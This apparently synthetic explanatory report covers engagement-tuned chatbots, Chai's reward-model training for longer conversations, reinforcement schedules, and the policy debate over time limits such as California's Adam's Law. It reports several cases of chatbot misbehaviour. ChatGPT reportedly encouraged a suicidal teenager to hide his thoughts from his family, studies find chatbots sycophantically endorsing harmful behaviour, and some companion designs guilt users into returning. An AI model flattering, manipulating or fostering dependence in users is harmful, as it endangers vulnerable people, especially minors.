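# Engagement-maximizing chatbots and the evidence on time limits, curfews and default settings

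## Engagement, reward schedules and kinds of time limit: the basics

A chatbot is a program that converses with people, usually in text. Most current chatbots run on large language models, which learn to write by predicting the next word across huge collections of text. Many people use them for work or study. Others use companion apps such as Replika, Chai and Character.AI, which are made for an ongoing personal relationship with a chatbot that plays a friend, a partner or a fictional character.

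The companies that make these chatbots have a commercial interest in long conversations and returning users, and some tune their chatbots to encourage both. Critics worry that this leaves some people unable to stop using them when they want to. The proposed remedies are mostly time limits (caps, night-time blocks, reminders to take a break) and changes to an app's settings, and most experiments on them have involved phones, social media and video games. The terms used to discuss these issues come from app analytics, animal experiments and medical trials.

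### Engagement and how companies measure it

Engagement is a measure of how much people use a product. Conversation length is a common measure for chatbots. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the company that runs Chai, defines mean conversation length as the average number of messages a user sends per session. Daily active use is the number of different people who use the product on a given day. Retention is the share of new users still active after a set period. For 30-day retention, Irvine and colleagues counted the users who chatted on the thirtieth day after their first conversation.

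Companies often care most about retention, but it is slow and expensive to measure because the same users have to stay on the same version of the chatbot for a month. Conversation length can be measured within hours, so it serves as a stand-in. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024) also measures the average time spent per visiting user, on the grounds that retention may not match what developers want to know. An app that a few people use for five hours a day, for example, may have poor retention but a very high average time. None of these measures shows whether users were later glad they had spent the time.

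Developers usually steer a chatbot towards such a measure with a reward model, a separate model that learns from examples how to score replies. In one version of the Chai system, a past reply counted as a good example if the user wrote back at all, so no human had to judge it. From millions of these examples, the reward model learned to estimate how likely a new reply was to keep the conversation going. When a user sent a message, the chatbot drafted several answers, the reward model scored each one, and the app sent the answer with the top score. Developers can also use the scores to retrain the chatbot itself so that it writes high-scoring replies. If they instead count a reply as a good example when the user gives it four stars, the same process selects different replies. An engagement objective is a training target or product metric that scores a chatbot higher when people use it more.

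### Reinforcement schedules

Psychologists call an event a reinforcement if it makes the behaviour just before it more frequent. A reinforcement schedule is the rule for which actions earn a reward and when. The standard catalogue of these schedules is Ferster and Skinner's *Schedules of Reinforcement* (1957), based on years of recording hungry pigeons as they pecked a lit key for a few seconds' access to grain.

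| Schedule | What earns the reward | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Every action | A vending machine in working order |
| Fixed ratio (FR) | The last of a fixed number of actions; on FR 100, every hundredth peck | A café card with a free coffee after ten purchases |
| Variable ratio (VR) | An action after an unpredictable number of repetitions, around a set average | A slot machine |
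| Fixed interval (FI) | The first action after a fixed time has passed | Checking the letterbox when the post comes at the same hour each day |
| Variable interval (VI) | The first action after an unpredictable time has passed | Checking for an expected email |

Working faster brings more reward on a ratio schedule but hardly any more on an interval schedule, just as checking the inbox ten times does not make the email come sooner. Baum (2025), in *Explaining Performance on Interval and Ratio Schedules*, expresses the difference in two equations, where *B* is the number of actions per minute and *R* is the number of rewards per minute. On a variable-ratio schedule that requires *V* actions per reward on average, *R* = *B*/*V*. On a variable-interval schedule with an average wait of *t* minutes, *R* = 1/(*t* + *a*/*B*), where *a* is 1 if the actions come at random moments and larger if they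 come in bursts. If a pigeon doubles its pecking from 60 to 120 pecks a minute, its food doubles from one delivery a minute to two on a ratio schedule with *V* at 60, but rises only from 0.98 to 0.99 on an interval schedule with *t* at one minute and *a* at 1.

Pigeons peck much faster on ratio schedules. But pecking faster on these schedules also earns more food, which might be what keeps the birds pecking. Ferster and Skinner tested this by wiring two boxes together. Each time a bird on a variable-ratio schedule earned grain, the next peck by a bird in the other box also produced grain. Both birds therefore got food equally often, but only the ratio bird could get food sooner by pecking faster. By the fourth session, the ratio bird was pecking two to three times a second and the other bird a little under once a second.

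The evidence for this well-known result is mixed. After 29 sessions, the ratio bird pecked in runs of about 75, at three pecks a second, with pauses of one to two minutes between runs. That averages less than one peck a second, which is no clear advantage over its partner. In another pair, the ratio bird stopped pecking when the schedule changed, and after a second attempt the two birds pecked at similar rates. A later experiment that Baum describes gives better support. Four pigeons alternated between the two schedules with the food rates matched, and they pecked faster on the ratio schedule, except when food came so often that the difference nearly disappeared. If a ratio schedule requires too many responses for each reward, the animal gives up, whereas interval schedules maintain some activity however rare the reward.

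The predictability of rewards affects behavior even when the average number of responses required stays the same. Animals on fixed schedules tend to pause after each reward, while those on variable schedules respond more steadily. Ferster and Skinner moved one pigeon from a schedule that averaged 360 pecks per reward to one that required exactly 360. The bird began to pause for long periods after each reward, and in the last 70 minutes of the third session it pecked only 250 times.

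What happens when the rewards stop matters more for habit. Behaviour that was rewarded only some of the time usually continues longer without rewards than behaviour that was rewarded every time. Psychologists call this the partial reinforcement extinction effect, and *Avian Emotions*, a review of research on birds, describes it as occurring in many species and a wide range of conditions. One explanation, set out in *Affective–associative two-process theory*, is that an animal used to frequent failure needs a longer run of failures to notice a change. Another, listed in *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, is that the animal has learned to carry on while frustrated because doing so used to bring rewards.

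Ferster and Skinner's records do not support the claim, common in popular accounts, that variable-ratio schedules, the kind slot machines use, are the hardest to quit. When the food stopped, two of their variable-ratio birds pecked roughly 3,000 and 5,000 times at the old speed, then slowed sharply, with long pauses. A bird with a variable-interval history pecked 18,000 times while its rate gradually fell. The comparison is rough because these are single animals with different histories.

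Even the broader effect, that responses fade more slowly after intermittent rewards, does not always appear. In *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning*, Sanderson, Austen and colleagues (2025) trained mice with sounds and lights that were followed by a sugar pellet either every time or half the time, and matched the amount of sugar per second of signal. The mice's responses to the signals then faded equally fast in both cases, although an earlier experiment with similar matching had found the usual effect. The mice in the 2025 study did not have to do anything to earn the pellet, so the study bears only indirectly on actions such as opening an app. *Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others*, a paper on slot machines, cites earlier researchers who judged the evidence that partial reinforcement plays a role in human gambling to be sparse. These findings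 do not establish whether a chatbot's replies follow any of these schedules.

### Habit, heavy use, compulsive use and addiction

Heavy use refers only to the amount of use. A habit is an action that a cue sets off with little thought, such as reaching for the phone on the bus. *Problematic Online Dating*, a systematic review, notes that people can hold back a habit when they need to, and it advises against treating frequent or habitual use as a problem in itself. Compulsive use is use that continues against the person's intentions and despite harm to them.

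Addiction is a clinical idea with stricter criteria. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, use a common list of six components: the activity dominates a person's thoughts, it changes their mood, they need more of it for the same effect, they feel bad without it, it interferes with the rest of their life, and their attempts to cut down fail. The nearest official diagnosis is gaming disorder, which the World Health Organization includes in its classification of diseases. To meet its criteria, a person must have impaired control over gaming, increasingly put it ahead of other interests and daily activities, and continue despite negative consequences, typically over twelve months. Chatbot addiction has no agreed definition. Shen and colleagues think the term fits some users, while the critics they cite see too little evidence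 of real impairment to justify it.

Minutes of use measure heavy use directly, but compulsive or harmful use only loosely. Someone who spends three hours a day writing stories with a chatbot, enjoys it and sleeps well is a heavy user without a problem, while someone who has resolved to stop but still opens the app every night and is exhausted at work may log only forty minutes. *When time slows down* makes the same point about social media, where two people with identical hours may differ in whether their use is a problem. *Prolonged social media use is not fundamentally problematic*, a study of a representative Hungarian sample, describes problematic use in terms of loss of control and damage to work, school or relationships. A trial that finds a drop in minutes therefore shows a fall in heavy use, but to show a fall in compulsive use it also needs to measure control and harm, for instance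 by asking whether people tried to cut down and failed.

People's own labels are a poor substitute for such questions. The psychologists Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood surveyed 1,204 US adults about Instagram, according to Scimex's *You're probably less addicted to Instagram than you think*. Nearly 20 per cent felt addicted, but less than 2.5 per cent met the criteria for being at risk on a clinical scale, Anderson says in Caltech Magazine's *#SoCaltech*. The distinction between habit and addiction matters in practice because a habit depends on its cues. An article in Nautilus on the same research suggests turning off notifications, logging out after use and finding something else to do at the moments that usually trigger scrolling. It is much less clear whether such small changes are enough for a person with compulsive use.

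### Kinds of restriction

The main restrictions act on different parts of a person's use:

- A daily cap limits the total minutes of use per day.
- A session cap limits the minutes of continuous use. The user can start again after a break.
- A curfew blocks use during fixed hours, usually at night, and leaves the rest of the day alone.
- A break reminder is a message that suggests a pause and that the user can dismiss.
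- A notification limit silences, reduces or groups the alerts that call people back to an app. If alerts arrive only at set hours, checking the phone moves from something like a variable-interval schedule to something like a fixed one.
- A default is the setting that applies unless someone changes it. Any of the other restrictions can be a default: an app might come with a one-hour daily cap already switched on.

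Caps and curfews can be hard or soft. The user cannot override a hard limit, but can dismiss or extend a soft one. The same limit can be hard for a child and soft for the parent who holds the passcode to the child's phone. A soft limit relies on the user's self-control at the moment when a compulsive user lacks it. A hard limit applies even when the user has a good reason to continue, and it may lead them to switch to another device.

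### How a trial isolates the effect of a limit

People who choose a time limit differ from people who do not. They may already be determined to cut down, or they may have just had a week of unusually heavy use, in which case their use would probably have fallen anyway. Comparing the two groups therefore mixes the effect of the limit with the effect of these differences.

In a randomized trial, researchers assign the limit to participants at random. With enough participants, the two groups start out alike on average in age, motivation, loneliness and even traits that nobody measured. Any later difference between them must come from the limit or from chance, and statistical tests can estimate how large a difference chance could produce. App companies routinely run such trials and call them A/B tests. Irvine and colleagues split new Chai users into two groups of at least 10,000, gave one group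 the version with the reward model and logged both groups' use for thirty days. They looked only at the difference between the groups, because growth of the platform or a change in the app's design could have affected use in both.

Randomization makes the groups in a trial comparable at the start, but dropout can make them differ later. Suppose a cap has no effect on 100 people, of whom 70 use an app for 100 minutes a day and 30 use it for 200. Their average is 130 minutes. If the 30 heavy users find the cap annoying and leave the study, the average among those who remain is 100, and the cap appears to have cut average use by 30 minutes a day.

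Non-compliance usually shrinks the measured effect of a limit. If a cap saves 40 minutes a day for people who leave it on, and half the group switches it off, the group saves an average of 20. It is safer to compare everyone in the groups to which chance assigned them, because counting only those who chose to keep the cap brings back the self-selection that randomization had removed. This comparison estimates what the limit does when people are free to get round it, which is usually the more useful number for a company or a regulator.

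Participants also know whether they have a limit, and those who expect it to help may report feeling more in control even if their behaviour has not changed. Logged use is therefore a valuable check on questionnaires.

However, the logs have to cover other apps, devices and times of day, because people who run into a restriction may substitute these for the restricted use. If a cap reduces use of one companion app by 40 minutes and the user spends 30 of those minutes with a rival chatbot on a laptop, total chatbot use falls by only ten minutes, but a trial that logs only the capped app would record a 40-minute reduction.

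## Three views on engagement-tuned chatbots and time limits

In the United States, the debate about chatbots tuned for engagement is mostly about minors, and in 2026 much of it centred on one California bill. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill, SB 1119 or Adam's Law, on 10 September, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. Among other safeguards, it sets time limits on minors' use of chatbots. The legislators who wrote the bill and many of its supporters believe that these products are designed to form habits and that children need built-in limits. Opponents of such rules answer that people spend hours with chatbots mostly because they get something out of it, and that parents should decide how many hours are too many. Other critics think that what a chatbot does matters more than how long people use it.

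### Habit-forming by design

The law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025, aged 16. According to court filings cited in *Nation’s Strongest Chatbot Protections for Children Advance in California Legislature*, a release from Senator Steve Padilla's office, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did, and encouraged him to keep his thoughts from his family. The bill's three authors, Padilla and Assemblymembers Buffy Wicks and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, see his death as a result of how companies build such systems. "These platforms are designed to create dependency," Bauer-Kahan says in the release. Adam's parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, supported the law, and Maria testified for it. When it passed, they said companies had released companion chatbots on children with "vastly inadequate protections", according to the office's later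 release, *A Victory for Children*.

The Assembly committee chaired by Bauer-Kahan reviewed the bill. Its analysis, *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), argues that companies' commercial interest in engagement gives developers a reason to favour whatever keeps a conversation going. Praise and agreement seem to do that. The analysis discusses at length sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. In the version of the bill before the committee, sycophancy meant validating a user's wishes "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement".

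The committee relies on a study by Stanford computer scientists in the journal *Science*, in which chatbots endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49 per cent more often than people did. Users also came to trust the flattering chatbots more and wanted to keep using them. "The very feature that causes harm also drives engagement," the researchers wrote, which leaves a company that tracks engagement with little commercial reason to remove it. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general made a similar complaint in a letter to the main developers, calling sycophantic replies "dark patterns", a term for designs that undermine a user's ability to choose freely.

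Several doctors and researchers go further and speak of addiction. An opinion article in Psychiatric Times (2025) calls the way these products are built "addiction by design". It argues that chatbots mirror a user's emotions turn by turn and try to agree, which can trap vulnerable people in a loop of dangerous thinking when they most need someone to interrupt it. Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) calls companion bots a public health problem and lists addictive design as one of three layers of harm, along with missing guardrails and damage to children's social skills. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, who describes the products as potentially "extremely addictive". Shen and colleagues also speak of addiction in some users.

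Small children raise an additional worry. Dana Suskind, a professor of surgery and pediatrics at the University of Chicago, points out that babies learn through eye contact, facial expressions and back-and-forth exchanges with adults. In Michigan Public's *The Trojan Teddy Bear* (2026), she argues that AI can engage children through this kind of social interaction in ways that earlier technologies could not. That could make it an extraordinary teaching tool, but companies may also want to hold a child's attention for as long as possible, a goal parents do not share.

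For these reasons, supporters want limits built into the product rather than left to families. Parents "can't compete with the engineering, can't compete with the algorithms", Newsom said at the press conference that Lecher covered. Adam's Law therefore makes the time limits default settings that only a parent can change, so they apply even if a family never opens the settings.

Some supporters of time limits give a reason that does not depend on addiction. The Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026) describes a federal bill by Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz that would also include time and memory limits for children. The one-pager justifies these limits by the risk of "chatbot drift", in which a chatbot's replies may become less safe as a conversation gets longer. The California committee cites researchers from Oxford, University College London and Imperial College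 London who describe how this could happen. The chatbot affirms a user's distorted belief, the user states the belief more strongly, and the next reply builds on the stronger version. The researchers call the result an "echo chamber of one".

The two reasons support different limits. If the problem is a habit, total time per day matters, so a daily cap is the natural remedy. If the problem is drift, ending a long conversation and clearing the chatbot's memory of it would make more sense, even for a child who uses the app only once a week. Laws that include both kinds of limit can satisfy people who disagree about which danger is greater.

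The Raine case supports time limits less clearly than its place in the campaign suggests. The court filings mainly concern what ChatGPT wrote. A time limit might have shortened the conversations, but it would not have changed the replies sent within that limit. Legislators evidently saw this, since they also made companies liable for failing to take reasonable measures against several kinds of harmful reply, including encouragement of self-harm and excessive flattery.

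Supporters also admit that the science is unfinished. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a twin bill says that the full effects of children turning to AI in place of human connection are unknown, but that many studies point to the "addictive nature" of these chatbots. Supporters argue for acting anyway as a precaution. Padilla wants to avoid "another repeat of the social media disaster". In ABC News' *A reckoning on social media addiction came late for many kids* (2026), Suskind says that society "had it all backwards" with social media, because it let companies release the product to a whole population before looking for harm. Brookings draws a comparison with drugs and medical devices, whose makers must show that their products are safe before selling them.

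### Heavy use as value to the user

Chai's founder, William Beauchamp, turned to companion chatbots after people ignored nearly everything else he built. In Latent Space's *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chat + AI with >1.4m DAU*, he recalls making a news chatbot and a recipe chatbot, neither of which found an audience. The day after his sister made a therapist bot, the app had 20 active users, who had spent an average of 20 minutes on it. Beauchamp concluded that people wanted a conversation where they could say anything without being judged and get an answer at three in the morning, when their friends were asleep.

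On this view, long sessions are a sign that the product works. Beauchamp puts a typical Chai session at about 90 minutes, compared with about 70 on TikTok. He thinks people who swipe through videos for 40 minutes feel lazy and regret the waste, but don't have "a sense of remorse" after chatting because they are taking part. "You feel like you actually have a friend," he says. Users with eating disorders or depression have told the company that the chatbots help them, and Beauchamp believes there is "something intrinsically healthy" about the interaction.

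He also thinks competition protects users. "You can't cheat consumers," he says. A person who gets bored with Chai can switch to Character.AI the same day, so only a better experience will keep them.

Beauchamp made a related argument in MLST's *Blurring Reality* (2025), a podcast episode that Chai paid for. According to MLST's summary, he compared AI companions to children's dolls and argued that shutting down difficult conversations does more harm than allowing them within guardrails. The hosts disclosed that they had pushed for more discussion of the drawbacks, but that some of it "got edited out".

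The claim about remorse is the most important part of this defence, because if heavy users of Chai have no regrets, most of them are not compulsive users. But Beauchamp is giving his impression of what users say, and people who left the app unhappy are less likely to write to the company. His point about competition is weaker. Easy switching between companion apps means that users can leave one for a better rival, but it doesn't show that people who want to stop using such apps altogether can do so.

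The analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection otherwise argues for regulation, but it quotes research by Fraser and colleagues that gives Beauchamp some support. According to this research, users value companion chatbots for their comfort, constant availability and freedom from judgement, especially in periods of stress, loss or illness. The chatbots often complement people's relationships rather than replace them, and users usually know that they are not talking to a person. The researchers also warn that emotional reliance on a chatbot may crowd out human relationships.

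The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank in Washington, makes the most detailed argument against legal time limits. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) accepts that children have come to harm and that some regulation is necessary, such as protocols for conversations about suicide. But Ambrose rejects calling chatbot use an "addiction" as scientifically and medically inaccurate, and sees the concern as the latest in a long series of fears about new technology, following those about television, video games and social media.

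Ambrose objects in particular to comparisons with tobacco and alcohol. Research has established that cigarettes cause cancer and lung disease, but it has not shown that chatbots harm health on anything like that scale. Every brand of cigarette also contains the same dangerous compounds, while chatbots differ widely. A customer service bot and a romantic companion are both chatbots, but a child is unlikely to become dependent on the first.

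From this starting point, government time caps look like "a blunt mandate". They replace the judgement of parents who know their child with a single number for everyone. They push companies to check every user's age to find out who is a minor. The caps are also likely to face First Amendment lawsuits on free-speech grounds, and children can get round them by opening a second account or borrowing a parent's. Ambrose makes a similar complaint about California's earlier rule that chatbots must suggest a break to minors every three hours. Streaming services choose whether and when to ask if viewers are still watching, and Ambrose thinks chatbot companies should have the same choice.

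A chatbot may also be most useful to its heavy users. Ambrose cites a Stanford study that found that one in eight adolescents use chatbots for mental health advice, and notes that much of rural America has too few professionals to offer it. Ambrose argues that something addictive for one child may be valuable for another.

The ITIF report recommends that platforms offer time limits as a parental control that is easy to find and use, so Ambrose does not oppose time limits as such. Ambrose also worries about some of the same design features as the supporters of Adam's Law. These include rewards that a chatbot unlocks after a certain amount of conversation, which could lead a child to stay up late to earn them, and companions that act sad or distant when a user fails to log in every day. The remaining dispute is over who should set the limit and whether it should apply when no parent has made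 a choice.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, is more concerned with privacy and teenagers' independence. *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026) criticises the federal bill for imposing one approach on families that raise their children very differently. The bill would require companies to offer parents a "family account" with a full record of a teenager's conversations and tools for analysing them. EFF argues that this would create a store of intimate information attractive to hackers, identity thieves and lawyers in civil cases, and that the bill would treat a high school senior much like a child in elementary school. The group points out that a 17-year-old doesn't need a parent's permission to borrow a library book. It would prefer regulators to use existing law against companies that deceive families or illegally collect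 children's data.

This objection applies more to monitoring and age checks than to time limits. A law could in principle cap a teenager's minutes without giving parents the transcripts, but it would need some way to identify teenagers, and EFF has long argued that age verification threatens the privacy and free expression of adults too. The group also opposes the GUARD Act, a federal bill that would ban AI companions for minors, because it would cut teenagers off from tools that EFF says they use every day.

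Business groups raise a more practical difficulty. An early version of Adam's Law would have prohibited chatbots from discouraging breaks or encouraging continued engagement. The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a letter from five trade associations to state senators, complained that the bill did not clearly distinguish harmful conduct from ordinary conversation. A friendly follow-up question and a plea for a child to stay both keep the conversation going. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* warns that detailed requirements for parental controls, including time limits, would "freeze product design at enactment".

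The industry is not united, however. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, supported Adam's Law and said the law combined strong protections with continued access to useful tools.

### What the product delivers

In August 2026, Meta agreed to limit minors' daily time on Instagram and Facebook as part of a settlement with 48 US states. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who had testified in the trial, called the agreement a "significant milestone" but was not satisfied. In *Time limits and a midnight cutoff* (2026), by Ortutay and Grantham-Philips, he compares such a limit to allowing children two hours of alcohol or cigarettes a day. "It's still as bad for you because of what's getting delivered," he says. He thinks teenagers may put the phone down when their time is up, but expects some to be distressed because the app's design leaves them wanting more. He would rather Meta address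 how its recommendations affect teenagers.

The harm from alcohol and cigarettes grows with the amount, so even a crude limit on drinking would do some good. Béjar's point therefore holds only in a weaker form. A time limit reduces a child's exposure to the product but gives the company no reason to make the product less harmful. The company could even respond by packing more into the permitted two hours.

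Ambrose's reply to the tobacco comparison, that chatbots are not all alike, also supports Béjar's case. If some chatbots are harmless and others are not, a uniform limit on minutes will restrict the harmless ones too much and the harmful ones too little, which is a reason for rules about what the product does.

Josh Golin, executive director of the child safety group Fairplay, similarly thinks the settlement gives parents too many tools to manage and puts too few restrictions on harmful features. Ortutay and Grantham-Philips report that the time limit will be on by default, but teenagers or their parents will have to choose a chronological feed or turn off autoplay themselves. Golin was disappointed that the settlement "does not turn off by default recommendation algorithms", which he says can connect children to predators and lead them to dangerous content.

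Béjar and Golin are talking about social media. A companion app usually has no feed to switch off, and its closest equivalent to a recommendation algorithm is the system that decides which reply the user sees. In *Kids’ AI Chatbot Legislation Must Treat Both the Causes and Symptoms*, Weiner (2026) makes the same kind of criticism of chatbots. He thinks their emotionally engaging designs risk manipulating young people, and that companies should make chatbots safe by design. Since that may take time, he wants strict data privacy rules and large penalties for injuring children in the meantime, both meant to change the companies' business models. Companies have a reason to maximize engagement as long as a child's attention and data bring in more money than they cost, and a large enough fine removes that reason without anyone having to specify how many minutes are safe.

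Others would regulate the chatbot's personality. *Introducing a Non-Personified Chatbot Default Setting as a Safety Guardrail for Minors*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that chatbots by default answer minors' questions without presenting themselves as someone with feelings. The group considers lawmakers' approach to social media insufficient for chatbots because social media did not imitate a person. An article in The Fulcrum likewise argues that it is dangerous to build technology that forms dependent relationships with children.

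Several organizations asked for changes of this kind during the debate on Adam's Law, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The Center for AI and Digital Policy supported the bill but wanted it to ban unpredictable rewards meant to increase a child's engagement, as well as features that simulate intimacy or emotional need. CFT, a teachers' union, wanted the bill to clearly prohibit programming chatbots to simulate friendship or affection with children. These groups think time limits alone would leave the main problem in place, though they do not oppose them.

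A more ambitious version of the argument would change how developers judge success. Pat Pataranutaporn, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, told KQED that people should evaluate AI by how well it improves human lives, not by short-term engagement. The 42 attorneys general made a similar but more concrete demand. They asked companies to "separate revenue optimization from decisions about model safety" and to tie staff pay and promotion to safety outcomes as well as growth.

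Design is much harder to regulate than time. Anyone can check whether an app locks after an hour, but it is far harder to determine whether a reply was manipulative, or whether a compliment was sincere encouragement or an attempt to keep the user engaged. Ambrose points out that one user may find "please" and "thank you" polite and another may find them sycophantic. Ambrose also cites a study in *Science*, apparently the one the California committee relied on, as proof that users prefer sycophantic chatbots even when the advice is bad. The committee believes this preference makes the design dangerous, while Ambrose sees it as a reason not to take away something people like. The finding is consistent with both readings because what people choose in the moment does not show whether they will be glad of it later.

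### The questions that divide them

Some of these disagreements are about values, such as how much freedom a 16-year-old should have or how far the state should go in overruling parents. No experiment will settle those. Others depend on facts:

- What do companies optimize these systems for? Bauer-Kahan says dependency, and Beauchamp says a better experience. Both could be describing the same software if the company measures a good experience by how long people stay. It therefore matters whether developers train chatbots on engagement itself or on something closer to users' considered judgement, and how much the choice changes the replies.

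- Do the rewards form habits? In 2025, an early version of an earlier bill by Padilla would have required companies to take steps against "unpredictable rewards", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Even Ambrose is wary of game-like rewards for children. The harder question is whether ordinary replies, with no points or prizes attached, can have the same effect.

- Is the resulting use compulsive? Ellison and the authors in Psychiatric Times think that some of it is addictive, Ambrose says that the research does not support the term, and Beauchamp believes that his users have no regrets. Evidence that people try to cut down and fail would count against Beauchamp, and evidence that heavy users are content and function well would count in his favour.

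- Which restrictions change behaviour? The authors of Adam's Law expect default limits to protect children whose parents never touch the settings. Ambrose expects children to switch accounts, and Béjar expects them to stop on time but go on craving the app. Trials can test all three predictions.

- Do findings from other media apply to chatbots? Padilla treats social media as a warning, while Ambrose treats the laws against it as a failed model that legislators are now copying. Experts who spoke to the Associated Press for the ABC News article said that the protections in the Meta settlement would not transfer easily, because young people use AI differently. A limit on Instagram mostly interrupts scrolling, but the same limit on ChatGPT could also interrupt a teenager's homework.

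## What chatbots are trained to maximize

The training methods Chai's engineers have described show what Beauchamp's idea of a better experience meant in practice. In their 2023 paper, Irvine and colleagues argue that the property to optimize in a social chatbot is how engaging and entertaining it is. They measured this by how long people chatted and whether they came back. Meta has since published a similar account of its own chatbot characters. The makers of general assistants such as ChatGPT say they have other goals, though user approval and return visits still influence what they build.

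### How Chai trained for longer conversations

Chai's team started with GPT-J 6B, an open language model with six billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). That is tiny by 2026 standards. They trained it further on novels and other literature because ordinary dialogue data had made its replies bland.

The team then needed examples of engaging and unengaging replies. Paying people to rank replies would have been slow and expensive, and annotators find it hard to judge what will engage someone else, so the team based its labels on users' behaviour. Suppose a conversation contains eleven chatbot replies, roughly the average CHAI reports in a blog post about the method. Under the simplest rule, the first ten count as engaging because the user wrote back, and the eleventh counts as unengaging. A stricter rule requires at least two more messages from the user, so the last two replies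 count as unengaging. The stricter rule worked somewhat better, but requiring four or eight more messages brought no further gain.

These labels are crude, since people also stop chatting for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, but they are free and plentiful. At the time of the blog post, Chai's chatbots sent over 70 million replies a day. Users ended about six million conversations, pressed the button for a new reply 14 million times, rewrote 2.1 million replies themselves and left 700,000 star ratings. The team could treat a request for a new reply, which it called a retry, as another sign of failure.

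The smallest version of the reward model trained on these labels had 124 million parameters, about a fiftieth of the chatbot's size. The model took the last few hundred words of a conversation as input and usually chose from four drafts per turn. If it estimated the chances of the user replying at 88, 90, 91 and 94 per cent, the user would see only the draft rated at 94 per cent.

Lowering the chance that a user stops after each reply by a few percentage points can make conversations much longer, because the user chooses whether to continue at every turn. Suppose a user stops after each turn with a fixed probability *q*. Everyone has one turn, and a share 1 − *q* of users then continue as if starting again, so the mean length *L* satisfies *L* = 1 + (1 − *q*)*L*, which gives *L* = 1/*q*. If *q* is 10 per cent, the average conversation lasts 10 turns. Cutting *q* to about 5.9 per cent raises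 the average to 17 turns, a gain of 70 per cent.

The share of very long conversations rises much more than the average length. When *q* falls from 10 per cent to 5.9 per cent, the share of conversations lasting more than 50 turns rises from about one in 200 to nearly one in 20. Real users do not all have the same fixed chance of stopping, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism. They show why the average can be a poor guide to what happens to the heaviest users, who matter most in a debate about compulsive use.

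### What the Chai tests found

Irvine and colleagues compared versions of the system in short A/B tests, usually lasting twelve hours, and ran longer tests on the most promising ones. Each tenfold increase in training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length. Going from four drafts to sixteen lengthened conversations by about another 14 per cent, but quadrupled the computation needed to write replies. Adding a one-second delay to replies shortened conversations by 3 per cent. The team settled on four drafts as a compromise.

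The paper's best-known results are an increase of up to 70 per cent in conversation length and of more than 30 per cent in retention. Its abstract presents the second as a consequence of the first, but the two figures come from different tests. The retention result comes from a thirty-day test on new users, in which the team compared three reward models with a system that had none:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
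|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Of the three reward models, the one that produced the longest conversations was the worst at bringing people back. Avoiding replies that users rejected hardly lengthened conversations but doubled the gain in retention. This gives Beauchamp's view some support, because people seem to return more when the chatbot gives them fewer replies they dislike. It also means that conversation length is a poor proxy for retention.

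The percentages are relative. If, without the reward model, 10 of every 100 new users were still active after thirty days, a 30 per cent increase would raise that number to 13.

Reward models based on users' stated opinions lengthened conversations much less than those that predicted users' behaviour. Chai asked users to rate about 5 per cent of replies, and 84 per cent of the ratings were the maximum four stars. A reward model trained to predict four-star ratings lengthened conversations by 1.2 per cent, which is too small to distinguish from chance. One trained to avoid one-star replies lengthened them by 8.7 per cent.

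### From choosing replies to retraining the chatbot

In the 2023 tests, the reward model chose among drafts but left the chatbot unchanged. Reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot's parameters until it tends to write high-scoring replies at the first attempt. In a common version called GRPO, the chatbot writes a group of replies to the same message, a reward model scores them, and the training makes the above-average replies more likely and the others less likely. In its blog post, CHAI planned to use reinforcement learning to get the benefit of several drafts while generating only one. CHAI also calls retention its "north star metric" in the post.

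By 2025 the company was using several such methods. In a press release (CHAI, 2025), it credited them with more engaging conversations and better retention after thirty days. It also said, citing the analytics firm Sensor Tower, that its users spent 196 per cent more time in its app than ChatGPT's users spent in theirs, or nearly three times as long. But people open the two apps for different reasons, and someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe may be finished in a minute.

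Chai also found a faster way to decide which models to keep. Beauchamp told Latent Space that the company has 5,000 users rate each new model, which takes about three hours, while a retention test took thirty days. The team could then evaluate 20 to 50 models a day. The app picks the best of several drafts before showing a reply, so the text appears all at once.

In its latest research summary, Chai reports a tenfold increase in computing power for reinforcement learning, applied to DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. It describes the improvement as continuous. The same page lists a talk by one of its researchers on "optimizing for user retention". Chai has therefore made its goal and training methods public, but the summary doesn't specify the reward. Its 2023 method makes it reasonable to infer, but does not confirm, that Chai still rewards replies that users are likely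 to answer. If it does, the training directly lowers the chance that a session ends.

The company now talks more about safety. In a July 2026 press release (CHAI, 2026), Beauchamp says that the team wants to delight customers and protect their long-term wellbeing, and describes a new safety system. The release still calls the app "designed to be the most engaging social AI", and CHAI's *Applied Research* page links better AI to "metrics such as monetization and engagement". Engagement and wellbeing are compatible as long as the replies that bring people back are also good for them, but the company has not published a test of what it does when the two conflict.

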